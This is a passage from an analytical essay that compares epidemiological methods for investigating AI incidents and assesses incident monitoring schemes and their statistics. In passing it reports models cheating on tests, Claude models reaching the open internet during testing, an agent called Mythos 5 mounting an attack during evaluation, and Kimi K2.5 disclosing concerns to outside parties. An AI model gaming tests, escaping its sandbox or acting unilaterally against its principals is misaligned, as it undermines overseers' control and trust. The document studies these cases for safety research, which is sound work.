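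Investigators would need a separate table of multipliers for each model, and a new one after each major update, because the same factor can affect models differently. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 7 for one OpenAI model, 31 for another and 62 for a third, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Multiplying the separate effects of several factors also doesn't always give their combined effect. Kimi K2.5 disclosed concerns about the surveillance company in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, so by the formula (RR − 1)/RR, that content contributed to at least 46% of the disclosures. Removing several possible motives together cut the rate to about 3%. Singh and colleagues found that moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself but lowered the rate noticeably once they had removed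 other reasons to object, so testing one factor at a time would have missed the country's effect.

### Looking for patterns across many users

Other proposals would monitor AI systems in ordinary use to find failures. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes recording each recommendation that an AI system gives to a professional, such as a doctor or loan officer. Software would score the recommendation for accuracy and agreement with professional guidelines, and note whether the professional overrode it. Over thousands of cases, low scores should predict overrides, much as high cholesterol predicts heart attacks. The paper cites smoking as a precedent for acting on such patterns without a known mechanism.

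The evidence for the scheme is very slight. One ophthalmologist reviewed the software's nine scores for three recommendations and agreed with eight. The paper reports this as an intraclass correlation of 0.89, a measure of agreement between raters, but 0.89 is just eight divided by nine. All three recommendations scored "high" for accuracy, so those scores could not show whether the software distinguishes good advice from bad. The ophthalmologist overrode only one recommendation, and it had scored "high" on both accuracy and guidelines, so the scores would have given a user no warning about it.

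The comparison with smoking is also weak. A smoker could have avoided cigarettes, whereas a low accuracy score mostly describes the failure that investigators want to explain. An override can't be counted as a harm either, because the expert who overrides the AI may be wrong. Tempest-Walters accepts this and would check the scores against real outcomes. But after an override, nobody sees what the AI's advice would have led to. The scheme might still give useful warnings, as voluntary reports did for RotaShield.

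In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether public incident databases could serve the same purpose. They took 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports. Using methods from epidemic surveillance, they assigned each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". They then did the same with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars.

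The two sources gave the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), when chance alone would produce about eight (9.7%):

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa this low means the press-based phases were almost useless as a guide to the official ones. This is partly because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while companies reported at least one collision every month.

Raw incident counts also depend on how much a system is used, not only on how dangerous it is. The database's monthly count stayed roughly flat, and Abraham and colleagues infer that the rate per mile was falling as cars drove further. They needed mileage data to estimate this fall, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They recommend that experts interpret the incidents, and show that some changes in the official figures match the arrival and departure of particular companies. But they already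 knew that history, so hindsight may have helped them find the matches. A fairer test would give the press reports to a panel that had not seen the official figures.

Better statistics cannot supply details that nobody recorded. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports of car accidents often lack any technical detail that would distinguish one cause from another.

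Companies can search their own logs instead, as Murphy's team searched hospital records. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to rule out that the search misses up to about half of such incidents.

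### What each method can support

The entries below are inferences from the cases, and they assume that investigators carry out each method well.

| Method | What it needs | Does AI supply it? | Strongest claim | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups (smoking) | Failures and total use, with and without the exposure | Only if companies share logs | The exposure raises the failure rate | Which failures it caused |
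| Case reports (thalidomide) | A rare, distinctive failure and a rough count of users | Often the failure, seldom the count | The exposure is a strong suspect | How often it causes harm |
| Withdrawing and restoring (halothane, GPT-4o) | A saved earlier version | Usually, for the developer | Something in the update caused the fault | Which part of it did |
| Grading single cases (Ms. A) | A full history | Often, in transcripts | The cause fits the known facts | The probability that it acted |
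| Blinded, randomised switching (statins) | Repeatable exposures and a subject that cannot tell them apart | Repetition yes, blinding doubtful | The change alters this model's failure rate in tests | Behaviour under untested conditions |
| Comparing periods (RotaShield) | Dated exposures that come and go | Yes, in usage logs | Failures become more common just after exposure | Effects of anything constant, such as training |
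| Performance-shaping factors (Guantánamo) | A record of conditions and a measured effect for each | Yes, for conditions in the prompt | A condition present at the time makes such failures likelier | That it made the difference this time |
| Replay (Mythos 5) | The model, the full record and the surroundings | The first two, if someone kept them | The probability that the incident needed a particular input | The model's motive, or a cause in its training |
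| Asking the model (ExploitGym) | Reasoning written at the time, or a testable explanation | Yes | A hypothesis worth testing | That the stated reason was the real one |

Experiments can show which facts a model's behaviour depends on, which is often as close as an investigator can get to a motive. Kimi K2.5 disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, compared with 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that the recipient's financial stake mattered and that a wish for public accountability was not the main motive. But the same behaviour might come from a motive to protect people's money or merely from learned conventions of business letters. Singh and colleagues also warn that it is hard to know everything an edit changes, since replacing Myanmar with Sweden, for instance, may make the story less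 believable.

An agent's beliefs are just as hard to establish. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. The later replays suggest that this belief made little difference once the attack was under way, but they do not show what Mythos 5 believed in July.
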